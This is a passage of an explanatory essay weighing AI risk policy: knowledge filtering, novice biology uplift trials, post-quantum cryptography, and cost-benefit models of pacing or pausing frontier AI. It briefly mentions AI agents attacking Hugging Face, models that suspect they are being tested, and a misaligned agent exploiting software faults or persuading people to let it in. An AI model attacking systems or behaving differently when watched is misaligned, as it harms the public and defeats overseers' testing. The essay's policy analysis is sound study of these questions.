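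The reduction was probably small because hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming. A model that can find and fix a fault in a program already has much of the skill needed to exploit one. Dangerous biology probably depends more on specialised facts, which are easier to filter out. Neither kind of filter can remove a discovery that nobody has made yet. No filter for known attacks would have removed the weaknesses disclosed in December.

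A company that keeps its weights private can leave the knowledge in the model and block certain requests, which lets it make exceptions for approved researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening these safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. But blocking protects the public only until someone releases a comparable model without the same safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI #197* that some new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. Moonshot says Kimi K3.1 Pro rivals the top American models at coding, so the lead may be short.

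Removing or blocking knowledge also fails to prevent many harms. Another of Aguirre's chapters, *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, points out that safeguards against misuse do nothing about job losses or the concentration of power, which can result from permitted uses. Filtering out biology knowledge would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, either.

### How much AI helps a novice in the laboratory

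A model may contain dangerous information without enabling many people to use it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to carry out biology tasks in a real laboratory, either with help from AI models or with only the internet. About four people (5.2 percent) in the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about five (6.6 percent) in the internet-only group.

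This is somewhat reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but so few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. By the usual formula for trial sizes, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to reliably detect even a doubling of the 6.6 percent rate. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

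Novices benefited much more when they worked at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that people with AI models were about four times as accurate as people with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. In the laboratory, people also needed practical skill, which is harder to learn from a computer.

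Penda's clinical officers in Nairobi similarly ignored much of the good advice they received from AI. The difficulty of turning a model's knowledge into results limits both the benefits and the harm of AI. Anything that makes AI easier to use in a hospital laboratory could also make it easier to misuse.

The trial ran in the summer of 2025, and by the time the results came out the following February, companies had already released newer models. These may help novices more than the models in the trial did, because they are much more capable and people have had more practice working with AI. Better automated laboratories could also reduce the need for manual skill. Evaluators would have to repeat the trial regularly, with more people, to know whether its reassuring result still holds.

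### Strengthening society's defences

If dangerous abilities are going to spread anyway, society can try to make them less harmful. Cryptography is a good test of this approach because a defence already exists. *Post-quantum cryptography* uses different mathematics that should withstand future quantum computers. The US standards agency, NIST, began looking for such methods in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in them. Work done to prepare for quantum computers has thus also given partial protection against another danger.

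They still have to install the protection. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that US government agencies have until 2035 to finish switching, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. Attackers are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule for judging how urgent this is. Information is at risk if

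time needed to switch + time it must stay secret > time until attackers can break the old code

Suppose attackers will be able to break a code in 2034 and an agency's messages have to stay secret for five years. If the agency switches to a new code in 2027, its last messages in the old one will no longer need to be secret by the time attackers can read them. If it waits until 2035, it will expose about six years of messages that should still be secret. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

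Defenders can also use AI to find and repair faults before attackers exploit them. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) describes an industry letter from August that calls this "the defenders' window". The window closes when attackers get models of similar ability. Repairs also help only after people install them, and an old medical device or factory controller may never receive one.

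Biological defences are slower, but some work against many diseases. Suppose, for illustration, that each infected person would normally infect three others. If cleaner indoor air prevented 40 percent of those infections and faster testing and isolation prevented half of the rest, each person would infect 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9 others, and the outbreak would shrink. Neither measure requires knowing in advance which virus is coming. Both would also help against natural epidemics, so they are worth having even if AI never contributes to an attack.

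Scher and colleagues doubt that defence will be enough against superintelligence, because they expect it to make so many new technologies possible that at least one will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against. The strength of this argument depends on how many dangerous technologies appear and how likely each is to have no workable defence. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of having none, the chance that at least one would have none is 88 percent with 20 technologies and 19 percent with two. Slower change would let people prepare for each technology separately, but it would not help against a technology that had no defence.

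Stronger defences would also limit what a misaligned agent could do. An agent can't use a known software fault to get into a system whose owners have fixed that fault. Such defences are useful against agents of roughly today's ability, but much less reliable against a system that can find faults nobody else knows about or persuade people to let it in.

### What would survive a ban on the most capable systems

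Most of the benefits that researchers have measured in medicine, science and logistics came from narrow AI, and some did not involve AI.

| Benefit | What produced it | After a ban on the most capable systems |
|---|---|---|
| More cancers and adenomas found | Narrow image-reading programs | Would survive |
| Fewer errors in Nairobi clinics | GPT-4o, an older general model | Would survive if people could keep using older models |
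| Rentosertib, the possible lung drug | Mainly specialised software | Would survive |
| Protein structures and weather forecasts | Narrow AI | Would survive |
| Shorter UPS delivery routes | Operations research | Would survive |
| Better distribution of medicines in Sierra Leone | A small learned model and linear programming | Would survive |
| Proofs of famous open problems | Frontier general models | Existing proofs would survive, but few similar ones would follow |
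| Cures for most major diseases within a decade | AI more capable than any in use | Mostly lost or delayed |

The table probably understates the benefits that a ban would prevent. Good trials take years, so the best evidence concerns older systems. The Swedish screening trial, for example, enrolled its last patient shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. General models may already be producing benefits that nobody has measured properly. Scientists also use them to write the software for narrow systems, so narrow AI would probably improve more slowly without better general models.

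The losses would also vary by field. Logistics would lose little, because language models were worse at ordering stock than a well-tuned traditional rule in the one test that compared them. Medicine would keep its current tools but might lose future drugs that depend on ideas no narrow system would produce. Mathematics would lose the most. A system built only for proofs might recover part of that loss, but it could also help people attack encryption, so governments would have to decide whether to allow it.

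A ban on the most capable general agents would preserve most of the benefits demonstrated so far but give up much of what AI's supporters hope for. It would reduce the risk of losing control to a new and more powerful system. It would not remove the dangers from narrow tools or from models whose weights are already public, so people would still need safer encryption and better protection against epidemics.

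## What slowing AI would cost and what it would buy

Slowing AI would make a catastrophe less likely if the danger comes from the pace of change. If the danger is intrinsic to the technology, a delay would give people more years before they face the risk but would not reduce it.

Modest slowdowns appeal mainly to people who think the risk from AI is serious and that they can reduce it in the time available. Anyone certain that AI would kill everyone the day it was switched on would want it never built, not just built a little more slowly. Even then, a year's delay would be worth something, because 8.2 billion people would live another year.

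Delay also has costs. Some patients would die before a cure arrived, and less careful developers might take the lead.

### What supporters of pacing want

In the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026), employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives the full text and a count of 1,224 signatures by the next day. By one estimate, the signers included almost 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's.

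The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a policy expert who had spoken to many of them and said they wanted only the ability to slow down later, not a pause. Soares thought the wording far too mild. He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2 to 20 percent chance of disaster or a 90 percent chance, the authorities would close it immediately.

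Amodei's plan is more specific. In September he proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments try to reach an agreement with China. In November he added an outline for legislation. Its most concrete limit on the rate of progress is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. A government agency could extend the period. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own.

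In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026).

### How much time a waiting period would buy

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, has estimated how much time these measures would gain. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he assumes the rules start in January 2027 and apply to every improvement in a model, however small.

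| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of very wide ranges. They may seem surprisingly small, since the waiting period applies again to each new model. But research continues during the wait, with the help of older models. Suppose the previous model lets researchers work 80 percent as fast as the new one would. A 75-day wait then costs them only 15 days of progress, and four such waits cost them 60 days. (This is a simplified illustration, not Lifland's own model.)

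The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström can hardly find words for the 14-day offer. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would take us to the point of no return, and that all progress stops during each wait. Even then, the policy would delay that point by only 6 × 14 = 84 days. If research continued at 80 percent speed during the waits, the delay would be about 17 days.

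Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in fog so thick that you can hardly see your own hand. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50. After seeing the 14-day offer, he revised that to 85. He thinks the only safe option is to stop the car.

How much slowing down helps a driver in fog depends on how far ahead the driver can see. On a dry road, a car needs roughly 70 metres to stop from 90 km/h, 63 metres from 85 and 28 metres from 50. If the driver could see 30 metres ahead, slowing from 90 to 50 would be enough, but slowing to 85 would not. In Häggström's fog, any normal driving speed is too fast. For AI, visibility corresponds to how early tests would reveal a model capable of taking control. The break-ins of 2026 gave some warning of dangerous behaviour, but newer models often suspect they are being tested, which makes early warning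 harder to get.

Lifland, less dismissive than Häggström, thinks waiting periods are promising and a 14-day trial is useful practice. But he expects making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

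### Whether rivals would catch up

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes why companies are reluctant to slow down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, two companies would both rather slow down together than race each other. But each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race.

Anthropic's record shows how competition can discourage a company from slowing down alone. The company once promised to stop training more capable models if it couldn't be confident they would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company later dropped the promise. An executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

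A company that stops alone can also delay the most advanced AI by no more than its lead, if its rivals don't slow down. If it is four months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay is at most four months, after which a possibly less careful company is in front. Stopping could achieve more if it persuaded governments or other companies to act. Häggström supports stopping for this reason and on principle. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

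Racing is a prisoner's dilemma only if the winner can expect to benefit. If companies believed that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, they would gain nothing by being first. The dilemma is strongest for people who think the risk is moderate, as many AI executives seem to.

Similar reasoning applies to governments. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Even a justified slowdown could also hurt people with no connection to the AI industry. Axios estimates that about 40 percent of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI.

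### Whether a pause could make progress more dangerous

Some opponents of a pause think that nearly all the risk of misalignment comes from sudden jumps in capability, which leave developers no time to learn from weaker models. They worry that a pause would cause such a jump when it ended.

Suppose governments banned large training runs for two years but let other research continue. If the computing needed for a given level of ability kept falling by two-thirds a year, developers would need a ninth as much when the ban ended. If chips also doubled in value for money every two and a half years, the same budget would go about 16 times as far. Developers could then jump straight to models they would otherwise have reached in stages. The jump might be smaller, because researchers find it harder to improve training methods without large runs to test them on.

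This is a good argument against a pause that limits only training runs and ends all at once, but a poor one against speed limits. If most of the risk comes from sudden jumps, limiting how quickly AI can improve AI should remove much of it.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists other ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to military projects or less cooperative countries. Governments might build a powerful enforcement system and later use it for other purposes, or a temporary pause might become permanent. If people paused too early and learned nothing, they might refuse to pause again when it mattered. None of these is certain, but supporters of a slowdown have to weigh the likely harm against the benefits.

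The other main objection to slowing AI is the loss of its benefits. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argue that pacing doesn't have to slow innovation overall. They would limit only the kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks, and encourage companies to move staff and computing power into safety research and useful products. Scientists might then get better tools sooner than if companies used their best models mainly to build the next ones. But companies may not do this voluntarily if building better models is more profitable.

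### A break-even calculation

A rough calculation can show how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. Suppose advanced AI would save 5 million lives a year, so a one-year delay would lose 5 million lives. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by 5 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or 0.06 percentage points. If AI would save 30 million lives a year, almost half of all annual deaths, the delay would have to lower the chance by 0.37 points.

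If a year's delay reduced a 10 percent risk to 9 percent, it would save 82 million lives on average, far more than either estimate of the lives lost to the delay. A two-month delay, as in Lifland's estimate, would need to lower the risk by only 0.01 or 0.06 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost.

This calculation leaves out the benefit of postponing a catastrophe, because extinction kills the same number of people whether it happens this year or next. Counting years of life includes that benefit. If delay leaves a 10 percent risk unchanged but postpones it by a year, the expected gain is 10 percent of 8.2 billion life-years, or 820 million. Suppose each person AI would have saved loses 30 years of life.

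| | AI would save 5 million lives a year | AI would save 30 million lives a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in extinction risk needed to break even, counting lives | 0.06 points | 0.37 points |
| Life-years lost through a year's delay | 150 million | 900 million |
| Life-years gained by postponing an unchanged 10% risk | 820 million | 820 million |
| Unchanged risk at which postponement alone breaks even | 1.8% | 11% |

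A year's delay is therefore worth it with the smaller medical benefit, even if it makes nobody safer, but with the larger one it causes a net loss of 80 million life-years. If people have 40 years left on average, extinction would mean losing 328 billion life-years, so lowering its probability by about 0.02 percentage points would make up for the 80 million.

Delay looks even better on this measure if AI is intrinsically catastrophic. Postponing a 90 percent risk by a year would gain about 7.4 billion life-years, and each further year of delay would gain as much again. Because the case for delay is just as strong every year, people who hold this view tend to support a ban.

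Delaying AI is not worthwhile if the risk is small and more time would not reduce it, or if the delay would add to the danger. A badly designed pause that raised the chance of extinction by one percentage point would add 82 million expected deaths, the same number that a well-designed pause would prevent by lowering the chance by one point.

The figures for lives saved by AI are invented, and even the lower one is far above anything trials have shown. Narrow AI could also provide some of the benefit during a delay. But the calculation leaves out everything AI might do besides preventing deaths, including making people richer.

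### Growth against survival

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has studied how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In the simpler of two models, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that using AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. Society should keep using AI as long as

*δ* × *v*(*c*) ≤ *g*

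where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life to someone who consumes *c*, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, and economists typically value a year of life at about $250,000, so *v* is about 6. At a 1 percent risk, the cost of using AI is 6 percent and the benefit is 10 percent. At a 2 percent risk, the cost is 12 percent, and society should stop immediately.

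As people get richer, extra income matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises. With a 1 percent risk, they should stop using AI once *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on *risk aversion*, *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With *γ* = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. People should then use AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, despite a one in three chance of extinction.

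With *γ* = 2, no amount of wealth can raise well-being above a fixed limit. If today's consumption is 1, then *v* = 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57 percent. People should therefore stop after four and a half years. This small change in an assumption about the value of money reduces the acceptable risk from 33 percent to 4 percent.

In the richer model, society decides once whether to use AI, and any extinction happens immediately. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting if AI raises growth to 10 percent.

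| Risk aversion (*γ*) | AI only raises growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

If well-being has a limit, even infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk only slightly, from 4.9 to 7.1 percent with *γ* = 2. Halving the death rate matters much more because it gives people more years of life, which is also what extinction would take from them.

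Someone with *γ* = 2 who faces a 10 percent risk should therefore refuse AI that only makes people richer but accept AI that also doubles their lifespans. This makes medicine the most important benefit to get right. Halving the world's death rate would save about 30 million people a year, but no trial has yet shown AI can do anything close to that.

Jones's figures can also be used to estimate roughly how much lost growth would add to the break-even calculation. With *γ* = 2, a year at 2 percent growth instead of 10 would reduce the well-being of an average American with 40 years left by about as much as losing seven weeks of life. To offset this, the delay would have to cut the risk by about another 0.3 percentage points. That is several times the 0.06 points needed to offset 5 million lost lives, but still small compared with a 10 percent risk.

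The main limitation is that Jones compares using AI with not using it, at a fixed level of risk. He acknowledges that waiting until research has made AI safer may be better. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

### Future generations

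Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people would think the risk of extinction is much worse, since extinction would also prevent future generations from existing.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates that every second's delay in settling nearby galaxies prevents more than 10 trillion potential human lives. He still puts reducing extinction risk ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few years would lose only a tiny fraction of that time, while extinction would lose all of it. Since one percent of a billion years is 10 million years, he calculates that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

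By the same reasoning, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about one in a billion. But a delay that only postpones the same risk is worth almost nothing, because it adds one year to a future that might last billions of years. So for someone who gives future people full weight, the case for slowing AI depends almost entirely on whether the pace claim is true, though even a tiny reduction in risk would be enough to justify it.

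The argument holds only if people care as much about possible lives in the distant future as about people alive now, and if humanity would otherwise survive for a very long time. Someone who rejects either assumption could reasonably prefer a calculation that counts only the living.

### Surgery for a fatal illness

Bostrom's 2026 paper makes that calculation. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for someone with severe heart disease, who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that a superintelligence could cure ageing. A person who could expect to live another 40 years would then live another 1,400. If the alternative is never to build it, building it increases life expectancy as long as

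(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. People alive today would therefore gain on average at any risk below 97 percent. The figure depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

Most people who want to slow AI don't want to wait forever, so Bostrom also calculates the best time to launch if safety research gradually reduces the risk. In his basic model, people should wait until the risk has fallen to

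(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (2.5 percent), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (0.07 percent), and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. This gives the following waiting times.

| Risk today | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 20% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No wait | 5 weeks | 1.6 years |
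| 50% | 9.4 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 15 years | 9.9 years | 4.7 years |

A short wait is enough to remove most of the risk if research progresses quickly, but waiting achieves little if research makes almost no progress. A long wait makes the most sense between these extremes, when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily.

But the formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its death rate of 2.5 percent would mean 205 million deaths a year, while Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. He chose the higher rate to match a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, but death rates rise with age, so fewer people die in the next few years than his constant rate implies. If the risk is 10 percent and falls by a tenth each year, using the actual rate changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting almost five years.

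More detailed versions of the model allow for safety research speeding up once people can study the finished system. In these versions, the best choice is often to pause for months or a few years at that point. Bostrom summarises the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei's waiting period is a little like this, because it comes after each AI model exists and before the company uses it to build the next. Amodei also thinks researchers can already learn a great deal from current models, which is a reason to start before the finished system is close.

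The best timing also varies between people. Someone who is old or seriously ill may not survive a five-year wait, while a healthy child has little to lose from one. Bostrom points out that giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore favour launching sooner.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström describes Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom is more cautious than this implies. He says the models don't support any particular policy, and he wrote in a discussion of the paper that he wouldn't necessarily endorse a view that counts only existing people. If future people count too, his 2003 argument strongly favours safety.

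### How likely people think catastrophe is

All these calculations need a probability of catastrophe, which researchers often call *p(doom)*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports several of the best-known estimates. According to Manx Radio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*, Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent refers to superintelligence produced by self-improving AI, and he considers the risk from today's models low. At the lower end, Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* calculates a risk of about 1.6 percent.

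| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Bates | About 1.6% | Catastrophe from AI that is out of control |
| Carlsmith | Over 10%, raised from about 5% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | AI catastrophe |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
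| MIRI's research leaders | Over 90% | Extinction, unless governments act aggressively and soon |

Some of these people disagree less than it seems from their numbers, because they are estimating different things. "Really, really badly" could include a permanent dictatorship in which everyone survives. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, while Carlsmith's runs to 2070. MIRI's assumes that governments don't take strong action, so someone who expects them to act could accept MIRI's whole argument and still give a much lower overall figure. Similarly, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment. We can't infer from that alone how likely he thinks they are to do so.

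Estimates of the risk also depend on the method. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six steps, and a commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* suggested that this tends to produce numbers that are too low. If you hesitate to give any step a probability above 80 percent, your total can't exceed about 26 percent. At 95 percent each, it would be 74 percent. But breaking an argument into steps also makes a weak step harder to overlook, so a low total isn't necessarily a mistake.

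People who think about AI risk for a living are more likely than others to find it worrying, while people who profit from AI have reasons to play the risk down. These biases may not cancel out. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to work out the odds. Forecasters can test a weather model against thousands of past days, but humanity has never built a superintelligence, so there are no past cases to test a forecast against, and a figure such as 10 percent is a considered judgement.

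Nevertheless, the break-even calculation shows that people don't need to agree on the size of the risk to support some delay. If a year of research would eliminate a tenth of the risk, delay would be worthwhile at any starting risk above 0.6 percent with the smaller medical benefit, or 3.7 percent with the larger one. Bates's estimate falls between these thresholds, and all the others in the table are above both. The more important disagreement is over whether a year of research would eliminate a tenth of the risk.

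Bates objects that an average can hide the most likely situation. For example, suppose you think there is an 80 percent chance that the risk is 1 percent, and a 20 percent chance that it is 50 percent. Your average estimate is 10.8 percent, although you think the risk is probably 1 percent. If you have to decide today whether to build the system, the average is still the right number to use, because you don't know which situation you are in.

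But waiting may let people find out which estimate is right. If research during a delay settled the question, they could build the system in the safer case and hold back in the other. Their overall chance of catastrophe would fall from 10.8 percent to 0.8 percent, even if the research did nothing to make AI safer. No real research programme would be that conclusive, and if nobody ran the experiments during the delay, the risk would still be 10.8 percent when it ended.
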